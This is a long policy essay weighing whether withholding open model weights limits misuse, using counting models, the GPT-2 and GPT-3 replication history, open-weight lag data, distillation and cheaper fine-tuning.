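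Zheng and colleagues did something similar with a larger open-weight model, GLM-5.3. Training it on 350 recorded experiments raised its score on Qwen3 4B from 36.6% to 45.6%. Excluding recorded decisions that a model had judged faulty raised the score to 48.2%, slightly above Opus 5.5. Some of the training material overlapped with the programming test, but that test accounts for only about half a point of the 11.7-point gain. The model judged 7.6% of all the recorded decisions faulty, but 12.8% of the decisions about where to get data, which beginners also find hard.

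### What the tests leave out

PostTrainBench runs on one GPU. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) gives agents eight GPUs and 24 hours to improve a Qwen model with 30 billion weights that handles text, images and sound, although Alibaba had already post-trained it. Gao and colleagues describe Agent² RL-Bench as a test of whether agents can design, write, debug and run reinforcement learning within a fixed budget. None of these tests comes close to the scale of Olmo 3's pre-training on 1,024 GPUs, where a mistake costs far more.

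The tests also give agents an unusually clear goal. An agent can train several versions, score each one and submit the best. Karpathy's autoresearch, the agent project behind nanochat's latest speed record, had a similar advantage because anyone can compare a nanochat run with GPT-2 in a few hours. A company that wants a helpful assistant for its staff has no such score until someone decides what "helpful" means and writes a test for it.

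The tests also do not involve novices. Researchers chose the base models, set up the machines, wrote the instructions, supplied the scoring program and looked for cheating afterwards. A novice would have to do most of this, perhaps with the agent's advice, and might accept a model that a specialist would reject. But a novice working with an agent could do better than an agent alone by answering its questions, supplying good examples and stopping a run that is not working.

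A trial of training tutorials could measure what novices contribute by giving one group of them a coding agent and also running the same agent alone. If the agent did just as well alone, the novices would have added nothing.

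## What withholding weights changes, and how to measure it

Coding agents, like earlier tools, make it easier both to change a published model and to build a rival to a withheld one. To see which effect matters more when deciding whether to withhold weights, a developer could estimate how many groups would obtain a given capability if it published the weights, then subtract the number that would obtain it if the weights stayed private.

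A group here might be a company, a university department, a criminal gang or three friends with a rented chip. A route is one way of obtaining the capability, and it is open to a group that can pay for it and also has the minimum skill it requires. If N is the number of groups with at least one open route, then

marginal effect of withholding = N(published) − N(withheld)

Groups that can get the capability with or without the published weights appear in both counts and cancel out. The marginal effect is therefore the number of groups that could get it only from the published weights.

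### The routes

| Route | What a group needs | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| The published weights | Chips to run or fine-tune the model, usually rented | Almost nothing after release |
| Another open-weight model | The same, and a model good enough for the purpose | Almost nothing after release |
| Training from scratch | Computing power, data, methods and skilled people | Lack of money or skill |
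| Distillation | A stronger model's answers, and a model to train on them | The stronger model's provider can limit or close accounts |
| A hosted service | A fee and little skill | The company can refuse the job |
| Theft | The means to break into a well-defended company, or help from an insider | The developer's security |

How much a group must spend depends on what it wants to do. The chips to run Llama 3.1 405B cost about $200,000, but Solaiman and colleagues also found that a company hosting the model charged $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens. Someone who only wants answers from the unmodified model can therefore start with a few dollars.

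A group that steals a model's weights can post them online for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues add that stolen weights might have none of the safeguards that developers build into open releases. They expect some of the necessary defences, such as securing the supply of hardware, to take years.

Because some companies fine-tune models on request, the effect of withholding weights depends on the capability someone wants. A museum that wants catalogue entries in its house style can use such a company, so withholding weights hardly affects it. Someone who wants a model with its safeguards removed will probably be refused, and so needs the weights. Withholding them can therefore have a large effect on that capability.

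### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 groups want a capability that requires a specially fine-tuned model. 900 can spend $1,000, 90 can spend $100,000 and 10 can spend $10 million. At each budget level, 60% of the groups have low skill, 30% have medium skill and 10% have high skill. No hosted service provides this capability, and nobody can steal or distil the model, so a group must either fine-tune published weights or train an equivalent model from scratch.

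| Case | Fine-tuning | Training from scratch | N(published) | N(withheld) | Effect of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: poor tools | $1,000, high skill | $10 million, high skill | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| B: good tools | $1,000, low skill | $10 million, middling skill | 1,000 | 4 | 996 |
| C: good tools, cheaper training | $1,000, low skill | $100,000, middling skill | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |
| D: as B, with an equal open model already out | $1,000, low skill | $10 million, middling skill | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

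In Case A, every group can afford to fine-tune, but only the 100 highly skilled groups know how. The ten richest groups can afford to train from scratch, and only one of them has the skill. In Case B, all 1,000 groups can fine-tune, and four of the ten richest have at least middling skill. In Case C, the 90 groups with mid-sized budgets can also afford to train from scratch, and 40 of the 100 groups that can afford it have the skill. In Case D, everyone fine-tunes the other model.

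Easier fine-tuning accounts for all of the increase from A to B. If fine-tuning alone had become easier, the effect of withholding would be 999. If training from scratch alone had become easier, the effect would still be 99, because the three rich groups of middling skill that became able to train a model could do so whether or not the developer published the weights. The hundredfold fall in the price of training between B and C changes little. Even if training from scratch cost only $1,000, the 600 groups with low skill still couldn't do it, so withholding would still stop them. Better tools therefore raise the effect of withholding until a substitute exists, and then the effect drops to zero.

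The example treats money and skill as independent, although rich groups can hire experts. If all ten of the richest groups hired experts, the effect would still be 99 in Case A and would be 990 in Case B.

The move from B to C could also take a long time. If better methods keep cutting the cost of a fixed result by 1.6-fold to 2.8-fold a year, a hundredfold fall would take about four and a half to ten years. Cheaper chips would shorten that. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) cites a projection of a 1,000-fold fall in five years; at that rate, the move would take a little over three. He argues that as costs fall, governments that rely on monitoring large concentrations of chips will lose track of more and more capable models.

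### What changes when groups share their models

One group can do the difficult work and post the result for others to use, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might misuse an open-weight model into ordinary users, who change nothing themselves, skilled developers with a single machine and public fine-tuning tools, professional teams, and well-resourced organisations comparable to the original developer. It treats the links between these tiers as more important than any one tier, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the altered version to people who couldn't have done so themselves. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, produced the framework with Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has a commercial stake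 in open release.

In Case A, if one of the 100 skilled groups posts its fine-tuned model, the other 900 groups can download it, provided they can run it. The effect of withholding then rises from 99 to 999, although the tools are as poor as before. Easy fine-tuning tools therefore matter most for models that nobody else has a reason to build and share, such as one trained on a single museum's records.

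But a group that trains an equal model from scratch can post that model too, which turns any of the first three cases into Case D. Suppose each group able to train from scratch has a 10% chance (again an invented number) of publishing its model, independently of the others. The chance that nobody publishes is 90% with one such group, 66% with four, and 1.5% with 40. The expected effect of withholding is then about 899 in Case A, 653 in Case B and 14 in Case C.

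If groups share their models, cheaper training from scratch reduces the effect of withholding much more than the first table suggests, because everyone could use the first model published, even though few groups would train one themselves. A developer judging whether withholding will work should look less at how many groups could train an equal model than at whether any of them is likely to release it.

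A model's size limits how many people can use its shared weights. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the added risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. A company that hosted an altered model for others would weaken that limit.

The effect of withholding can also be temporary. If an equal open model appears nine months after a developer decides to withhold, Case B turns into Case D and the effect falls from 996 groups to zero. Withholding would still have kept the capability from those groups for nine months, which might be long enough to prepare defences or might achieve very little.

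### Ability and harm

N counts the groups able to do something, and most of them may not want to do harm. Many of the 996 groups in Case B could be museums, schools and small businesses, which lose out when weights are withheld. The groups that withholding can't stop are also the richest and most skilled, so a hostile government might be among the four that remain. Stopping 996 groups could therefore reduce harm by much less than 99.6%.

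Researchers who study harm directly usually ask about marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open-weight models create compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search. The paper's analysis has six steps. The analyst describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then estimates how much of that risk exists without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. Next, the analyst examines the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could cope with the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

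Routes and their costs belong mainly in the first and fourth steps. N does not account for the steps on defences. If spam filters catch a fraudulent email regardless of who or what wrote it, a thousand more groups able to write one may cause little extra damage.

Kapoor and colleagues found six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete by this standard. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong. In their own preliminary analysis, the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for faked sexual images of real people. They made these judgements in February 2024 and expected such assessments to change as models improved.

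The framework alone doesn't determine whether a developer should publish. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it includes no method for weighing marginal risks against marginal benefits, and that it cannot cover risks nobody has thought of. They also allow for different baselines. For example, an analyst can compare an open release with a paid service, but must then check how well the service's safeguards work, because users sometimes get around them.

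The US government adopted similar reasoning a few months later. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked for a study of powerful models with widely available weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments on the subject. Most of those that discussed marginal risk supported it as the test, including comments from Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk or benefit as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

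- It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than with other technologies, including search engines and smaller AI models.
- It goes beyond what weights already in circulation make possible.

Case D fails the last condition because the new release adds nothing to what an existing model provides. The closed-weights condition corresponds to counting hosted services among the routes. NTIA also expected the gap between the resources needed to customise a model and to train one to keep widening, which would keep the real world closer to Case B than to Case C.

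NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but did not rule out future restrictions either. It recommended that the government watch for warning signs, including how long a capability takes to appear in open models after it appears in closed ones. That lag roughly measures how long the effect of withholding lasts, but not how many groups withholding stops in the meantime.

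NTIA called it extremely difficult to quantify marginal risks and benefits, partly because researchers mostly study models that are already public. Evidence strong enough to justify keeping a model private might therefore arrive only after someone has developed or released a model with the same capabilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

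N is somewhat easier to estimate than marginal risk, but nobody appears to have estimated it for a real model. An analyst could take the costs from published training runs such as Olmo 3 and the minimum skill from trials with novices, if anyone ran them. The number of groups at each level of wealth and skill would be mostly guesswork. The estimate might still show whether withholding the weights would affect ten groups or ten thousand, which is often what a developer needs to know.

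### Small steps

Any measure of added risk depends on what the new model is compared with. In August 2025, OpenAI was preparing to publish gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. The open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss-120b, so publishing it added almost nothing on this test beyond what they already offered. But the best models scored within five points of the estimated score of human experts, so the addition could be large compared with a world without language models.

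*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which of these comparisons they use. If every developer compares its model with the most dangerous one already available, each release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

Simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose ten releases follow one another, and each allows 50 more groups to obtain a capability than the one before. Every developer can truthfully report an effect of 50. If N₀ is the number of groups able to obtain the capability at the start, and N₁ to N₁₀ are the numbers after each release, the ten effects add up to the whole change:

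(N₁ − N₀) + (N₂ − N₁) + … + (N₁₀ − N₉) = N₁₀ − N₀ = 500

Nothing is wrong with any of the ten calculations. But unless somebody adds them up, nobody makes a decision about the 500.

*International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares a gradual rise in risk to a frog not noticing that its water is slowly coming to the boil. It proposes setting a tolerable level of risk before making marginal comparisons. Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning in the 2026 edition and describe marginal risk as one possible approach that is complicated in practice. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

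NTIA had already addressed part of this objection. It used marginal risk to avoid treating open models more strictly than equally risky alternatives, but added that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. Comparing a model with its latest rival shows whether one developer's decision will make a difference, and comparing it with a fixed starting point shows whether the overall situation has become too dangerous.

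### One developer's choice and everyone's

Suppose two developers in Case B have equal models. If neither publishes its weights, four groups obtain the capability, and if either or both publish, all 1,000 do. If both have published, each can correctly say that withholding its own weights would have changed nothing. But if both had withheld, 996 fewer groups would have obtained the capability. Adding the two individual effects gives zero, which greatly understates the effect of both withholding.

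The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects that marginal reasoning is anti-cooperative as a general policy, because developers ought to coordinate on not building systems with unacceptable risks. The post also argues that there are only three to ten leading developers, so each one's share of the total risk should naively be at least a tenth. Dividing the risk this way makes sense when each developer creates a separate risk, such as an accident with its own system, but not for published weights, because the first release can have the whole effect and the next nine almost none.

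The same problem arises between countries. NTIA warns in the *Policy Approaches* chapter of its report that if other countries able to develop such models don't restrict their release, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. A national rule could therefore place its full burden on domestic developers without changing N.

Developers also influence one another, so it can be a mistake to treat others' behaviour as fixed. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies by a British research organisation, warns that one company lowering its safeguards could lead many others to do the same. It also disputes the assumption that following a competitor adds no risk. Accidents such as bad health advice are likely to increase with the number of users, so a second release can do harm even when it gives no group a new capability. One developer's decision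 to withhold weights may also make others more willing to wait. But in a case described in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a developer judged a release by its own framework, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations.

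## The argument that others will train an equal model anyway

A developer that expects rivals to publish similar models within weeks may see little point in withholding its own. Some researchers go further and hold that anyone determined enough can now learn to train such a model. Set out as premises, their argument is:

1. The skill to train a strong model is now public.
2. Lack of skill was what kept others from matching a withheld model.
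3. So an equal model will soon be available, whatever the developer does.

The conclusion is that withholding weights achieves little.

A good deal of evidence supports the view that others will train an equal model anyway. Free code, Hugging Face's playbooks and coding agents already supply much of what a newcomer needs to train a small model, and open-weight models have repeatedly caught up with closed ones within months. The argument doesn't require that everybody be able to train a strong model, since one group that posts its model is enough for all the others. Withholding weights also hinders research. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) argues that keeping weights private is not enough to prevent misuse and mostly stops outside researchers from studying the models. If the misuse will happen anyway, that research is lost with no gain in safety.

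An equal model could also appear for reasons unrelated to public skill, for example because a rich company matches the withheld model with experts it already employs. The cause matters to the developer. If tutorials let others catch up, more people will be able to do it every year, and nobody can do much to stop them. But if catching up takes a large company with thousands of chips, how soon an equal model appears depends on what a few companies and governments decide.

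### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI changed its position in May to what it called a staged release. It published a version with 355 million weights that month and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

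Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 by early June. He had taught himself machine learning in his spare time and, before the project, had never used Google's TPU chips or built this type of model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimates that the project took him about 200 hours and €600 to €800. Google provided the expensive part, about a week on a machine more powerful than the one OpenAI had used. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, but kept it private after talking to other researchers.

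Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was much worse than the original. Researchers often measure a language model by its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. In *Addendum*, Leahy reports that GPT-2 scored 8.6 on one of three tests and his model scored 109. He had not noticed the gap because he had let test text mix with the training text and had used measures he did not fully understand. He needed OpenAI's help to establish how far behind his model was. He doubted that it wrote as well as the smallest GPT-2.

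Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, did better. As they and their colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2*, they started from the public code for Grover, a similar text generator by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. They changed what the code trained the model to predict and kept most of its settings. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training text, so they collected their own from web pages Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They used a public archive of Reddit posts, somebody else's scraping code, free programs for extracting and sorting the text, and the tokeniser OpenAI had published with the small GPT-2.

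Google donated the computing, which the students valued at about $50,000, close to Karpathy's estimate for OpenAI's own run. Their model had perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests, and they published its weights before OpenAI published the original's.

Leahy had worked mainly from OpenAI's paper and guessed at the details it left out, while the Brown students started from a program that had already trained a comparable model. Collins found something similar among laser builders, none of whom succeeded from written descriptions alone. But in the case of language models, the knowledge missing from the paper was in code that anyone could download.

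Gokaslan and colleagues concluded that "an overwhelming number of interested parties" could replicate GPT-2. That goes a little beyond what they had shown, because the students on the team were already trained in computer science, two of their professors were co-authors, and they had a gift of $50,000 in computing, which few interested parties could expect. OpenAI said in August that more than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2, and that none had published a full-size model. So people could match the model some time before an equal one was available to download, partly because several of the groups, including Hugging Face, also chose to be cautious.

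Even so, the GPT-2 case fits the argument fairly well. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated people could replicate the results even if OpenAI never released the model. By November others had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release mainly to give the field a test case of the full process.

### GPT-3 and the 23 months it took to match

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020 without publishing its weights, was a harder test of this argument. The main evidence comes from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities of nine language models, including GPT-3. He estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, about 280 times as much as GPT-2's.

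DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but it kept the weights private. The first group to copy GPT-3 deliberately and succeed was at Meta, which released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests, and Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. Cottier gives these estimates for the two projects:

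| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The estimates are rough, and he thinks GPT-3's final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $33 million. He attributes part of the saving to newer chips, which could be up to six times more efficient, and says that better public knowledge and software also made the work easier.

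Cottier found that a lack of computing power held other groups back most, followed by a lack of machine-learning and engineering expertise. Data and ideas mattered much less, because data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas were already public. He estimates that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project, though he is very unsure of the ratio, and it excludes the cost of finding and hiring people with the right experience. He ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the factor that sped groups up most, followed by gifts of computing power, such as those behind both GPT-2 copies, and then open-source tools for large-scale training.

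He also estimated how far money could make up for a group's lack of skill. A group with about $2 million for computing could make almost no mistakes, and would need the staff and chips of the top three to seven laboratories. With about $10 million, it could waste some runs and use its chips less efficiently. About four people would then be enough, with a combined two years of full-time experience training models with at least a billion weights. That is a modest amount, about six months each, but people can't get it from a tutorial.

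Cottier guesses that the lack of an open program for training at this scale delayed EleutherAI by about two months on its largest model and Meta by about two weeks. Cottier also guesses that publishing all of a model's settings saved others about 8% of the computing needed to copy it. These savings are useful, especially for the smaller group, but they explain only a little of the 23-month gap.

The premise that lack of skill was what kept others from training an equal model fails for GPT-3, at least as stated. Lack of skill did hold groups back, but mostly ones that also lacked the money. Cottier was 85% confident that, in the first two years, the only organisations to publicly produce a comparable model were machine learning companies with more than $10 million, or partnerships that included one. EleutherAI tried to copy GPT-3 but ran short of chips after reaching a model with 20 billion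 weights, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

A defender of the argument could reply that a model like GPT-3 is now far cheaper to train than it was in 2022, but developers have no reason to withhold such a model today. Cottier warns that his conclusions rest on a few cases, that many of his figures could be several times too high or too low, and that he took little account of anything after August 2022.

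### The diffusion cascade

When a developer withholds the weights of a model that nobody else fully knows how to make, other groups still publish datasets, smaller models, software and details of their methods. In what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade, each publication fills in part of what was missing, until someone can build an equivalent model without access to the original.

Later training runs reused code, settings and data from earlier ones. Nvidia trained an enlarged GPT-2 with 8.3 billion weights, and the code became Megatron-LM, a framework for large training runs. EleutherAI used Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, a similar tool from Microsoft, to train its 20-billion-weight model, GPT-NeoX-20B. Black and colleagues lacked the resources to search for good settings, so they took them from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. That paper had no model of the same size, so they chose a learning rate between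 those of the two models closest in size. The training ran on 96 A100 chips. Part of the training text was OpenWebText2, a successor to the dataset that Gokaslan and Cohen had assembled for their copy of GPT-2. Meta and the BigScience project then used Megatron-LM to train OPT-175B and BLOOM, and published their training logs.

The students' dataset has stayed in use longer than their model. Four years after they made it, it was being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

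People also carry knowledge along the cascade. Leahy, whose GPT-2 copy had failed, co-authored GPT-NeoX-20B, and what he learned from the failure would not have been in anyone's documentation. GPT-NeoX-20B had a mistake of its own, a coding error that made the model use two separate components where the team had meant it to use one. They noticed too late to restart, though later small-scale tests suggested that the error did no harm.

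The cascade is good evidence that the skill to train models is becoming public, and it continues whether or not a particular developer publishes its weights. But it can slow down when leading developers publish less. Cottier thought it 70% likely that the top three would do so, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since stopped disclosing basic facts about some of their largest models. Laboratories that publish their weights have made up for some of this. For example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which it trained with the Muon optimiser from the speed contest.

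### How long a lead lasts now

The premise that an equal model will soon be available has held up better than the claims about skill. Outsiders had to wait about two years before they could download a model that matched GPT-3. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Llama 3 405B, but DeepSeek R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

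Epoch AI measures this open-weight lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The lag is how long ago the best closed model had the score that the best open-weight model has now. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier edition gave three months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, did the same for an index of hacking and computer-security skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also estimated the lag on cyber tasks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days individual open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models already had.

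| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| General capability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cyber skills, best open-weight model, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Cyber tasks (UK AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months |
| Checking photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |

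A developer deciding whether to withhold a model should probably expect an equal open model to take somewhat longer than four months to appear. The four-month average covers general ability, and the lag seems to be longer on cyber skills, which are among the likelier reasons to withhold. Developers can also tune open models to public tests, which would make them look closer to the leaders than they are in use. And the comparisons start when a closed model becomes public, although its developer may have had it for months by then. DeepMind had Gopher for about a year before announcing it.

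The lag could grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that Chinese models, which include many open-weight models, might fall up to nine months behind. It cited tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and reports that Z.ai had delayed releases because it lacked chips. This is a forecast by journalists, and the article supports it partly with Epoch AI's figure for the gap in cyber skills, which the article presents as a gap in general intelligence.

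### Who makes the matching models

None of the models in the table came from amateurs following tutorials. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Z.ai makes GLM-5.3, and Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese news article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that nearly all the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from China. It lists a few American exceptions, such as Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron. The Chinese government supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, in part through a state fund of about $8 billion.

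Amateurs training from scratch have matched only much older models, as nanochat shows, and those who fine-tune instead have to wait for a laboratory to publish a model.

Equal models appear mainly because a few well-funded companies train them and choose to give them away, and those companies can change their minds. Meta published the Llama models and later kept Muse Spark closed. According to @IT, Moonshot AI attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2, and Alibaba has restricted commercial use of its largest recent model. RedMonk found that companies are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that their reasons for waiting have shifted from safety checks towards business. A licence will not stop a criminal who already has the weights, but other groups cannot download weights that a company never publishes.

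The argument's defenders can fairly reply that only one company needs to release an equal model. With half a dozen capable laboratories in two countries, a developer would be rash to count on all of them holding back. But a release is likely because of those laboratories' funding and strategy. Taking every tutorial off the internet tomorrow would probably make little difference to when the next Kimi model appears.

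### Distillation

Withholding weights also doesn't prevent distillation, because a developer that sells access to a model has to show customers the model's answers. A rival can pose as a customer, send many questions, discard the bad replies and fine-tune its own model on the rest, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with Claude.

In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly distilling American models and hinted at sanctions, @IT reports. Tom's Hardware says that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation. It also says that Anthropic described stronger defences in October. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with these defences and with companies hiding their models' full reasoning from users. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of any model's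 ability came from distillation.

Fine-tuning an open model on a stronger model's answers may not be enough by itself to match the stronger model. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned several small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the results about as good as ChatGPT because the models had picked up its confident, well-organised style. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the new models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

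Later results are more favourable to distillation, at least for reasoning. The Qwen model more than doubled its score on a mathematics competition after DeepSeek trained it on answers from DeepSeek's own R1, and style does not affect whether those competition answers are correct. DeepSeek had advantages that a rival would lack. It could see all of R1's reasoning and ask it as many questions as it liked, and Alibaba had already trained the Qwen model well in mathematics. The two findings are compatible if distillation mostly transfers ways of using knowledge that the base model already has.

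Distillation therefore helps groups that already have a good base model, either their own or a published one, to follow a leader more closely. It makes an equal model more likely, but the outcome now depends partly on what the developer does. A developer can limit how much each customer asks, close suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, though each of these also annoys honest customers. It can also delay selling access, so that others have no outputs to distil in the meantime.

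### What a few months are worth

Without its claims about skill, the argument is that withholding works only for a while, perhaps four months for general ability and somewhat longer for cyber skills. Someone who wanted to withhold a model could accept that and say they only hoped for a delay. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes GPT-2's staged release as an attempt to "buy time" to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The delay also repeats with each new model. If every leading model stays private and an equal public one appears four months later, defenders with access to the private models always have four months' warning.

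The value of the warning depends on whether people can do anything useful with it. OpenAI and its partners worked hard during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release, but at the end there was still no reliable detector for machine-written text. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI tried to build detectors but reported accuracy only in the low to mid 90s in percent, when a useful detector would need 99.9% or more. If one post in 1,000 is machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time will catch 95 of the 100 fakes in 100,000 posts and wrongly flag 4,995 posts by people.

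OpenAI also watched forums where people might plan misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found some discussion of misuse, mostly by people with little technical understanding, and no sign of anyone attempting it on a large scale. They could not rule out misuse by governments or skilled criminals, who are harder to observe. GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, so the episode provides little evidence of how much withholding the weights for nine months would help with a model that was as dangerous as feared.

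The case for delaying the release of weights is stronger for software flaws, because people can fix them. If a private model can find serious flaws in widely used programs, its developer can report them, and the programs' makers may have half a year to repair them before an open-weight model can find the same ones. A delay of months helps much less with defences that take years to build, such as securing the supply of hardware for data centres.

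A leak can also end a delay early. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

Developers shorten their own lead by publicizing what a model can do. Cottier ranked publicity above every other factor that speeds the spread of such models. He estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing about GPT-3, another six months might have passed before anyone else discovered a model with its abilities, with a range of one to 18 months. He thinks OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months, and DeepMind delayed Gopher's by about nine, partly to delay wide access to powerful models. But a developer that stays silent to buy time also keeps outsiders from preparing for the new abilities.

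A delay also holds back some defenders. When hackers attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the company tried to get help from closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used Z.ai's open-weight GLM instead, as @IT recounts. A developer can reduce this problem by giving selected defenders early access, as OpenAI did with four research organisations in 2019. Each arrangement required long negotiations over a legal agreement, which would take up much of a four-month lead.

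## The argument that easy fine-tuning makes released weights more dangerous

Easier training also makes published models easier to alter, which in the worked example greatly raised the effect of withholding weights. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. Fine-tuning needs weights to start from.
2. Easy tools put fine-tuning within reach of people who could never train a model from scratch.
3. Some people who would do harm have lacked only that skill.
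4. No equal open-weight model is already available.

On this argument, releasing a model's weights now enables more people to do harm than it would have a few years ago, so withholding them prevents more harm.

The claims about weights and tools are easy to accept, given how little it now costs to fine-tune a model that someone else has pre-trained. The claims about skill and rival models are less certain, and both have to be true of the same people. Suppose M people would do harm with an altered model. Lack of fine-tuning skill was the last obstacle for a share s of them, and a share u of those could not have got the same result from a model already public. Once the tools become easy, a release equips this many additional people:

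M × s × u

Suppose there are 10,000 such people (an invented number). If s is 30% and u is 50%, the result is 1,500 people. If u is only 2%, the result is 60, however easy the tools are. Both shares vary widely between kinds of harm.

### Cheaper fine-tuning and shared costs

*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed version of the argument. It treats risk as the product of hazard (how common and severe the sources of harm are), exposure and vulnerability, and claims only that easier fine-tuning increases hazard. Total risk could still fall if people became better protected.

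Half of their case concerns cheaper fine-tuning, which they attribute to adapters, quantisation, better training algorithms and training data written by other models. Their example is small groups that want to carry out a chemical attack. In symbols, a group attacks if the benefit it expects, b, is greater than the cost, c. The benefit depends on the group's motives, so fine-tuning affects only the cost. Coaching from an altered model lowers the cost by some amount d, while better defences raise it by some amount e. The groups that change their minds are those for which

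c − d + e < b ≤ c

If d is greater than e, more groups attack. How many more depends on how many were already close to attacking, which nobody knows. Chan and colleagues thought the models of 2023 could not yet help much with such an attack, so they applied the argument to later models.

Some groups can afford to fine-tune a model but lack the expertise. Chan and colleagues split this expertise into writing the training code and gathering the data. They expected tutorials and free frameworks to make writing the code a fairly insignificant obstacle, but thought the difficulty of gathering data would depend on the subject. Removing a model's safeguards is very cheap and needs no hard-to-find data. Adding dangerous knowledge that the developer left out is harder, partly because some of that knowledge may be tacit and not on the internet.

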